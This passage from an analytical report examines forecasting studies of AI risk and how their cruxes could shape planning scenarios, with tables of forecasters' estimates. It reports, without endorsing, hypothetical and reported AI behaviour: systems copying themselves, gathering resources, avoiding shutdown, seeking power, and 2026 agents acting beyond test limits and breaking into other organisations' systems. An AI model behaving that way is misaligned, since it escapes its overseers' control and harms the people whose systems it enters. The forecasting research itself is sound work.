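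| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.76 | 0.90% | 25% | 3,200 | 1.35% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 3% | 0 | 0% | 20% | 6,400 | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.41 | 0.00% | 11.5% | 4,600 | 2.04% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.39 | 0.01% | 5% | 2,000 | 1.51% |
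| AI passes a coding milestone | 70% | 0 | 0% | 65% | 980 | 0.48% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 5% | 0 | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0 | 0% | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.02% | 43% | 14,000 | 8.93% |

Each group's top five questions due by 2030 begin with one about its own peers, but the two lists don't otherwise overlap. Most of the concerned group's top questions were about alignment and signs of its failure. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technology and real cases of AI systems seeking power. That fits their arguments, since many of them thought killing every human would be very hard and doubted that AI systems would seek power by default. A scenario team would probably build its grid on alignment research and war between major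 powers if it consulted only the concerned group, and on lethal technology and election interference if it consulted only the sceptics.

Answers to the peer questions show how little the groups trusted each other's judgement. The typical concerned participant would learn something if superforecasters became more worried, but the typical sceptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers became less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about researchers would not have changed their estimates.

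That distrust may have influenced other scores too. The question about lethal technology depends on what a panel of superforecasters thinks, and a panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether alignment had been solved. A sceptic who ignores a solution to alignment might think alignment doesn't matter, or might distrust the panel. A team could find out which by asking the same question with a different judge.

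Six questions had a median VOI of zero in both groups. They included questions on near-term US growth, AI-written articles and apps, and whether concern about AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. More than half the participants in each group saw no connection between 4 per cent growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Questions on coding had slightly higher VOI, but both groups already expected AI to pass the milestone in the table.

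Growth above 15 per cent a year had by far the highest score in the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, and eight less likely. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on the way. As an axis, explosive growth would have the same fault as the strict AI law that Chloe and Dev read in opposite ways.

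A low score can also come from poor wording. Participants in both groups thought AI risk depended partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of it scored zero. One concerned participant wouldn't have changed their estimate much because such examples are easy to produce. The evaluator question is about similar behaviour but scored much higher, probably because it concerns what the most advanced systems can do outside the laboratory. A team should therefore try several wordings before dropping a topic.

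The way the researchers combined scores also matters. A sceptic who gave the median answer at every step of the evaluator question would have put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent now, the chance of the evaluators' finding at 1 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe after that finding at 1 per cent. That person's VOI would be about 63 millionths, over 80 times the median in the table. There may be no such sceptic in the group. One real sceptic gave the finding a 15 per cent chance but would barely have changed their estimate afterwards. Anyone who has only the published group medians, and not the individual forecasts, can badly misjudge how much a question matters to the group.

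### Red flags and green flags

Red flags are the events that would most alarm someone, however unlikely, and green flags are events that would greatly lower that person's estimate of the risk.

The sceptics' red flags all involved AI causing damage or showing that it could. Their median estimate would rise about tenfold if an AI influenced an election on its own, or if evaluators found the dangerous abilities in the table. The two escalating disasters would raise it further. But the median sceptic gave each of these events a chance of 1 per cent or less. War between major powers was a red flag for the concerned group, whose median estimate would rise from 25 to 40 per cent if one broke out. They thought such a war fairly likely, so it was also one of their highest-scoring questions.

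The groups shared one green flag, a fall in corporate AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level. This would halve the median sceptic's estimate to 0.05 per cent and lower the median concerned participant's to 10 per cent. Another green flag for the concerned group was a language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed into it, and whose makers could support this with robust theory. Their median estimate would fall to 8 per cent, because several of them thought such a model would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work.

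Planners can use a red flag as a signpost or write one extra scenario around it, but it usually makes a poor axis. If a team put escalating disasters on one axis of a grid, two of the four scenarios would contain an event that the median sceptic gives about a 1 in 400 chance.

Whether an event is a red flag can also depend on how long participants spend forecasting. When concerned participants spent ten minutes, their median estimate of catastrophe given the escalating disasters was 37 per cent, well above their starting point. When they spent an hour, the median was 17 per cent, which made the same event a green flag. Individual answers in the hour-long exercise ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. One plausible explanation for the lower median is that some participants used the extra time to think about how governments would respond to the disasters.

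### The question that would narrow the gap most

The best convergent crux was whether ARC Evals or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI systems could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the VOD, the expected change in disagreement, for each of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The evaluator question, including its flash version, was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs. No other question was best for more than seven.

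The researchers worked through the median pair, to whom they gave the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15 per cent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 per cent, which makes the compromise probability about 22 per cent. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap 5.35 per cent smaller than today's on FRI's logarithmic measure. The researchers took 5.35 per cent off today's 22.7 points and reported a new gap of 21.48. A plain average of the two gaps in percentage points is closer to 21.7, so the best crux in the study would close the gap by only about one point on average.

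Even that small convergence depends on the evaluators not finding the abilities by 2030, which both Yael and Blake think is the more likely result. Yael would then move closer to Blake's view, because she would have seen several more years of progress without the danger she expected. If the evaluators did find the abilities, Yael would become more worried, Blake's view would hardly change, and the gap would grow by more than seven points.

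In other pairs, some concerned participants would be more worried by the finding, because it would mean powerful AI was arriving sooner. Others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. The answer would make no difference to many pairs, and a few would disagree more.

The question about alignment researchers would widen the disagreement most. In the median pair for that question, Riley put the risk at 30 per cent and Claire at a ten-millionth of 1 per cent. Riley's estimate would fall to 15 per cent if the researchers halved theirs and rise to about 34 per cent if they didn't, while Claire's would stay the same in either case. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the expected gap would grow from 30 points to about 33.

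A scenario team could easily turn the evaluator question into an axis, since it has two clear ends, a date and an observer, but the median sceptic gives one of those ends a 1 per cent chance. Suppose the team crossed this axis with one for war between major powers, and the two events were unrelated. With the sceptics' medians, the scenario where neither happens would have a probability of 97 per cent, and the scenario where both happen would have a probability of 1 in 5,000. With the concerned group's medians, those probabilities would be about 66 per cent and 3 per cent. Planners expect every scenario in a set to be plausible, and the sceptics could reasonably object to three of these four. The same problem will arise whenever the camps disagree mainly about whether something will happen.

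### Building a conditional tree

The adversarial collaboration scored each question separately against catastrophe by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues wanted questions that led to one another, so they started by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Their larger question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

1. **Ask for an estimate.** Each person began by giving their own probability of that outcome.
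2. **Ask what would change it.** The person then named events that would significantly change the estimate. Each event had to be at least 10 per cent likely, but an event further down the tree could be 10 per cent likely on the assumption that an earlier one had happened. Two such steps in a row have a combined probability of only 1 per cent.
3. **Write precise questions.** The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with objective conditions for a yes and a deadline such as 2030, 2050 or 2070.
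4. **Score them.** Eight superforecasters, most of whom hadn't proposed any of the events, estimated how likely each one was and how a yes or a no would change their view.
5. **Assemble the trees.** The researchers ranked the questions by VOI and arranged high scorers by date, with one tree for the sceptical superforecasters and another for the concerned experts.

Three questions that the experts found informative illustrate the branches. The first is whether, by 2030, AI systems will take control of people's lives through administration. This would include AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for more than a year, or stopping at least 5 per cent of its voters from taking part in a national election. The second is whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable an expensive AI system after it has sought power. The third is whether, by 2070, there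 will still be no AGI that passes the best alignment tests and that experts believe to be aligned.

Unlike a ranked list, a chain like this gives scenario writers the turning points in order. A story could begin with an administrative takeover in the 2020s and branch on whether developers manage to shut down a dangerous system in the 2040s. But because the experts had answered different sets of questions, the researchers multiplied the experts' average estimate of 17 per cent by the average factor by which a yes or no to each question would change an expert's estimate. The results show the effect of each question alone, so a writer can't use them to find the risk at the end of a whole branch.

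### Against the questions people already ask

McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two existing platforms. The same eight superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten from the platforms. These are the top five of each, with the mean POM:

| From the interviews | POM | From the platforms | POM |
|---|---|---|---|
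| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| AI takes administrative control from people | 3.55% | Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on a machine passing the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
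| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every platform question. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

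The study by McCaslin and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test of crux-based questions. It shows that asking experts what would change their minds produces questions that forecasters expect to change their own minds. However, it compared these questions with the most popular ones on platforms where people choose questions they find interesting or important in themselves, rather than searching for informative ones. Questions from a workshop whose members rate uncertainties for importance would probably have been harder to beat, but the study didn't include any.

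The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because with eight raters one person can have a large effect on a mean. The event in the top question is close to being an early stage of the catastrophe, so the question's high score isn't surprising, and a scenario built on it would begin after much of the damage had happened.

The difference in subject matter may be more useful to scenario writers than the difference in scores. McCaslin and colleagues sorted the interview questions and a larger collection of platform questions by topic. About 20 per cent of the interview questions concerned harm caused by AI, compared with 7 per cent of the platform questions, and 20 per cent concerned alignment, compared with 12 per cent. The platforms had more on the pace of AI progress and on social, political and economic change. A team that took its uncertainties from the platforms would therefore find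 plenty on how fast AI improves and relatively little on how it might go wrong.

The superforecasters gave a high score to one economic question, about revenue from deep learning, which is a reason not to conclude from the adversarial collaboration that all economic indicators are uninformative.

In both studies, experts also care more about alignment, while superforecasters respond to concrete harm. This is weaker confirmation than two independent studies would give, because the same institute ran both, and its staff considered cruxes from the tree interviews when they chose questions for the collaboration. For example, an attempt to disable a power-seeking AI appears in both studies.

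These exercises take far more effort than a workshop. If the median participant's hours were typical, the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration spent about 1,200 hours on it in total, not counting the researchers' time. A dozen people at GO-Science's two workshops would spend about 70 hours in total. McCaslin and colleagues recommend their full process only for especially important topics with large research budgets. Otherwise, they suggest shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each, perhaps with help from language models or a crowd of paid volunteers.

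### How far to trust the rankings

The adversarial collaboration had 11 people in each camp, so many of its rankings could be accidents of who took part. Most of the highest-scoring questions stayed near the top when the researchers tested for this, but many others were impossible to tell apart. A team can use such a list to pick a handful of candidates, but the ranking isn't a good reason to prefer the eighth question to the twelfth.

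The median sceptic's most informative question scored 9.5 per cent of the maximum, and the median concerned participant's scored 5.3 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because each person's best question was the highest of more than 30 rough guesses, and the highest of many such guesses is usually an overestimate.

In the adversarial collaboration, the researchers used each participant's other three answers to calculate their estimate after a "no", a method that magnifies small errors when the crux is likely to resolve "yes". Suppose a forecaster puts catastrophe at 20 per cent and gives a crux an 80 per cent chance. If she says that a "yes" would leave her at 20 per cent, a "no" must leave her there too. If she says 21 per cent, her calculated estimate after a "no" is 16 per cent, and if she says 22 per cent, it is 12 per cent. An answer of 26 per cent would give a negative probability.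 Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 forecasts, about 2 per cent of the total, for logical inconsistency, but they could not detect careless answers that were logically consistent.

The study didn't collect forecasts on combinations of answers, so it shows only that no single question due by 2030 would settle much of the disagreement. A scenario team can't learn from it how much several answers together would reduce the disagreement, or which two cruxes would make the best pair.

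The collaboration also produced slight evidence that people might not change their minds in the ways they predict. Concerned forecasters often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had begun to pay attention. The general change in mood may have mattered more to them than any one policy, but a question about a single policy would have missed its effect either way.

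The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since turned to other forecasting work. Its posts from July to November 2025 introduced a long-running panel of AI experts, checked the near-term accuracy of the 2022 tournament and covered biosecurity risks from language models. None of their titles mentions a new round of crux scoring.

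## Near-term indicators and long-run worldviews

In FRI's adversarial collaboration, answering the best question due by 2030 would close only about one point of the 23-percentage-point gap between the median pair. Most of the disagreement about AI risk probably rests on something else, perhaps events after 2030 or broad assumptions about how the world works that people apply to any new technology. Scenario writers need to know which, because an axis is more useful when planners can tell which end the world is approaching. Planners can check by 2030 whether an AI system has learned to copy itself, but not whether societies always adapt slowly.

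### Where the camps agree

Both camps expect very capable AI. Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent. The sceptics' low estimates of the risk of catastrophe therefore don't come from doubting that anyone will build it.

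The camps also give similar odds to severe harm in the long run. The researchers asked about human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance to at least one of these within 1,000 years, and the median sceptic 30 per cent. But they expected the harm at different times:

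| When one of these harms happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the columns don't add up to 100 per cent.)

The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both groups worry about AI but disagree strongly about the timing.

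The longer period explains only part of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups, because the 1,000-year question also counted harms that humanity could survive. Most of it came from counting these lesser harms. The concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptical group's for existential catastrophe by 2100, less than five times for the wider set of harms before 2100, and 1.3 times for the wider set over 1,000 years.

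Other FRI surveys fit this pattern. Karger reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the 2022 exercise that preceded the collaboration, experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent and superforecasters at 1 per cent. Their estimates for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity were 20 and 9 per cent. The order reverses for much smaller harms. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance, and the median expert 62 per cent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

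An axis from "AI does serious harm" to "AI does no serious harm" would therefore miss much of the dispute, because the camps disagree more about whether humanity would recover from such harm.

### Two ideas of what is normal

In written comments, and in follow-up calls with three of them, the sceptics explained why they expect humans to stay in charge long after AI outperforms them at most mental work. Some took self-driving cars as a sign that a long tail of difficult tasks will still need people. Others thought that robots would lag behind software, and that an AI would need physical abilities to gain power over physical resources. Firms and governments might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this future a 20.4 per cent chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 4 per cent. None of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios includes it.

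Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI could act on the physical world through computer systems or by persuading, bribing or blackmailing people.

Rosenberg and colleagues think a more general difference lies behind these arguments. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humanity will survive alongside something smarter. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient.

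Each camp also treats its own expected outcome as the default. One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival. The choice of which steps to list can also tilt a risk map towards optimism or pessimism, and no event due by 2030 will show which list is right.

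All this is an interpretation of comments, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not estimate how much of the gap worldviews explain. Karger thinks the evidence supports the long-run and worldview explanations. Part of that evidence is that the short-run questions explained little of the gap, but poorly chosen short-run questions would also have explained little.

### Sorting arguments by type

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) approaches the same problem without asking anyone for a forecast. It uses transcripts of the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series whose guests include leading proponents and critics of AI.

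1. **Extract the arguments.** Language models pulled out 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, with the premises that supported each one. Two models did every task separately and a third combined their answers. The models also filled in premises that a speaker had left unstated.
2. **Label the premises.** Each premise is a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.
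3. **Pair opposing arguments.** The models compared every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. On existential risk this gave 9,182 pairs, and in 7,526 of them the conclusions contradicted each other.
4. **Find the roots.** Within each contradictory pair, the models looked for incompatible claims and set aside any that would disappear if the speakers settled another one.

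These are the average shares of the root disagreements, with definitions making up the remainder:

| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

Speakers talk about facts much more than they dispute them. In the arguments on existential risk, facts made up about 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11 per cent of the premises and 26 per cent of the root disagreements.

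Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Their disagreement is typical. They differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. The FRI study found similar differences over pace and recovery.

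Koçak and colleagues conclude that the debate on existential risk should be easier to resolve than a clash of values, because accumulating evidence will settle forecasts and research can narrow disputes about causes. They point out that FRI's adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict.

However, their five categories don't include disagreements about what counts as good evidence. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and Yampolskiy replies that an existential risk allows no second chance. The models classed this as a dispute about facts, but the two men disagree about whether the historical pattern applies. The jobs debate depends on a similar question, whether new work will replace lost work as it has before, and there the disagreement shows up mainly as forecasts. Some of the disagreement listed in the table under facts and forecasts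 is probably about worldview, and evidence would settle that part more slowly.

The shares also depend on the models' labels. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them, but they did not check how the models sorted the speakers' disagreements. The panel is also unusual because its members were all guests on one podcast.

The study is still useful to scenario writers because Koçak and colleagues reduce each debate to a contrast between two named positions. On existential risk, the contrast is between design and emergence, meaning whether the makers of AI can anticipate and control its behaviour. On jobs, it is between continuity and rupture, meaning whether the history of technology remains a reliable guide. The second contrast also describes the FRI camps well.

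### When short-run forecasts came due

The XPT tested whether worldviews show up early. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October 2022. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and FRI published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

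The groups turned out to differ on AI after all. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
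| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single result, they favour the experts' forecasts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the ratios between the columns for all four gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

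The experts did worse on the climate questions. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts in both fields had expected faster change than superforecasters did, which proved more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen. The disagreement about how quickly the world changes may therefore extend beyond AI, as Rosenberg and colleagues suspected, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

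FRI also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, so a team can't use these results to decide which camp's view of 2100 deserves more weight.

The scoring also does not show how being wrong affected anyone's long-run views. As FRI notes elsewhere, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the scoring relates their accuracy to risk estimates they made before seeing the results. Superforecasters surprised by the Olympiad result may since have raised their estimates of extinction, or concluded that mathematics has little to do with it. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

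### The 2030 cruxes in late 2026

Two of the cruxes from the 2023 collaboration now look closer to a "yes". In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had acted outside the limits of their tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The break-ins don't settle the evaluator question, because they demonstrate at most some of the abilities that METR or a similar group would have to find.

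The other crux is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power. The crux's rules count autonomous hacking as power-seeking, so the incidents may meet the power-seeking half of the condition. Companies paused some of their training afterwards, and a judge would have to decide whether that counts as trying to disable a system.

FRI's panel reports don't show whether forecasts of catastrophe changed with these events. The LEAP survey on major risks ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the disclosures, and FRI planned to devote the next survey to AI's benefits. The answers on major risks are a baseline for a later comparison.

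Expectations about AI's importance had already risen by then. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. This is better evidence of convergence than anything in the adversarial collaboration, although the question is about AI's importance, not its danger.

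AI also came close to one of the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey had closed. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours in May.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project pushed their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same project, reports only slightly shorter timelines. On an axis based on the date of AGI, their forecasts would have reversed direction within about a year.

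### Slow axes with early signposts

A scenario team can base an axis on a question that will be resolved by 2030, which planners can track but which explains little of the disagreement among experts. A difference in worldview, such as whether to expect continuity or rupture, probably explains more but may not be settled for decades. A compromise is to use the worldview as the axis and attach near-term indicators to it.

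This can work when the two worldviews give a signpost different probabilities. Suppose a planner thinks the concerned camp and the sceptics are equally likely to be right. The median concerned participant gave the evaluators' finding a 25 per cent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 per cent. If evaluators report the dangerous abilities, the odds become 25 to 1 in favour of the concerned view, a probability of 96 per cent. If they don't by the end of 2030, the odds become 75 to 99, a probability of 43 per cent. The planner would therefore learn a lot if the event happened, but very little while waiting for it.

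A question with more balanced odds would be better. Participants also forecast whether, by 2030, an AI would write software better than itself at writing AI software and deploy it without asking permission. Pascal, a concerned participant, gave this a 75 per cent chance, and Ash, a sceptic, gave it 10 per cent. A planner who started with even odds between their views would give Pascal's view 88 per cent after a "yes" and 22 per cent after a "no".

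Ash's own estimate of catastrophe would barely change in either case, from 0.1 to about 0.12 per cent at most. This doesn't matter to the planner, because a signpost, unlike a crux, doesn't have to change the mind of someone who holds the view. It only has to be more likely if one view is right than if the other is.

But the event must also follow from the worldview. The camps' median probabilities that the US government would require safety testing by 2030 were 80 and 10 per cent. By the same arithmetic, that would be an excellent signpost, but someone can be right about American politics and wrong about AI. The XPT's near-zero correlations are a reason not to treat every correct forecast as support for the forecaster's whole outlook.

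An indicator can be weak even when it is based on the reasons people give for their views. Several sceptics said that dangerous AI would need great advances in robotics. One question asked whether an AI system could assemble a complicated model car from instructions by 2030. Flint, the sceptic with the median score on that question, gave it a 75 per cent chance and would not have changed their estimate of catastrophe whatever the answer. Assembling a model car may be too small a step towards the advances the sceptics had in mind.

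The overall pace of AI progress is the most promising candidate. In the LEAP survey on major risks, FRI described a slow world, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2 per cent in the slow world and 10 per cent in the rapid one. If these were the only possibilities, learning which was true would have a VOI of about 7 per cent of the maximum, whether the expert gave rapid progress a 20 or a 50 per cent chance. This is similar to the best cruxes from the adversarial collaboration, where most questions about single capabilities scored close to zero. The comparison is rough because the catastrophes differ and the 7 per cent comes from panel medians.

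The pace of AI progress has another advantage over explosive economic growth. Optimists and pessimists in the LEAP survey agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt, whereas participants in the collaboration interpreted explosive growth in opposite ways.

Planners still need indicators they can check before 2030. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find out which early indicators predict later capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that does something similar for one worldview, in which AI systems automate AI research and capabilities then surge. People can interpret the same measurement differently. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and FRI asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what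 they would expect to follow from several hypothetical cases. A scenario team could ask its members similar questions before fixing its signposts, and drop any signposts they interpret in opposite ways.

An indicator's wording can also exclude relevant events. The median LEAP expert gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. FRI didn't count this because the models were already out. Forecasting questions need strict rules, but a planner watching for government intervention should have taken notice. Teams could write down in advance which near misses would also make them revisit their plans.

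An axis for pace would still leave out the question that divided the camps most, which was whether humanity could recover from the harm. Early signposts for this are hard to find. Even after two escalating disasters caused by AI, the median sceptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 1.3 per cent, and concerned participants disagreed about whether such disasters would raise or lower their own estimates. Planners who use recovery as an axis would have to prepare for both outcomes without expecting early warning of which one is coming.

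## Surveys and panels: how the choice of experts changes the cruxes

The finding that the FRI camps disagree most about recovery rests on the answers of 22 people FRI selected. A different 22 might have produced different cruxes, just as a different dozen people in a workshop might have voted for different axes. A panel's list of cruxes depends on who agrees to take part, whose opinions they defer to, how the organisers word the questions, and whether the participants know the terms used.

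The wording of a survey question can change the answer by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires firms to put the machines to work, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. Different framings of the same definition shifted estimates by 10 to 15 years. A team could therefore record a crux between two panellists who were only thinking of different events.

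Better wording wouldn't remove every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, also warns that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's path.

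### Two outlooks, two vocabularies

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether AI experts who know the vocabulary of AI safety worry more. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and just under a tenth were AI safety researchers.

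Participants rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then read a short passage and rated the statements again. Field took the statements from 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to standard arguments for existential risk. Field used a language model to extract the experts' objections, then reworded the most common ones.

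The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, and they knew more of the safety terms. One person can hold beliefs from both clusters. For example, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

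These are the average ratings for four of the statements:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

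The professions' average answers differ by more than a point on the off switch and on today's methods, but hardly at all on self-preservation, a premise of many arguments for AI risk. Every average in the column for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

Technical vocabulary can hide agreement. Sixty-three per cent of participants had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51 per cent agreed with the plain statement about self-preservation, which is one part of that idea. A team that wrote its questions in technical language would miss the views of people who have an opinion on the matter.

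Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But familiarity may not explain the gap, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and safety researchers learn the terms at work. Some of the links are also weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The reading passages barely changed anyone's ratings, which counts against Field's explanation, though they took under five minutes to read and so were a weak test.

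About 90 per cent of the people Field emailed didn't respond, and those already interested in AI safety may have been the most likely to respond. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey. The nine statements also limited which clusters could appear. They didn't cover one participant's view that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", or another's concern about slow structural harms such as growing inequality.

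### Disagreements about facts and about blame

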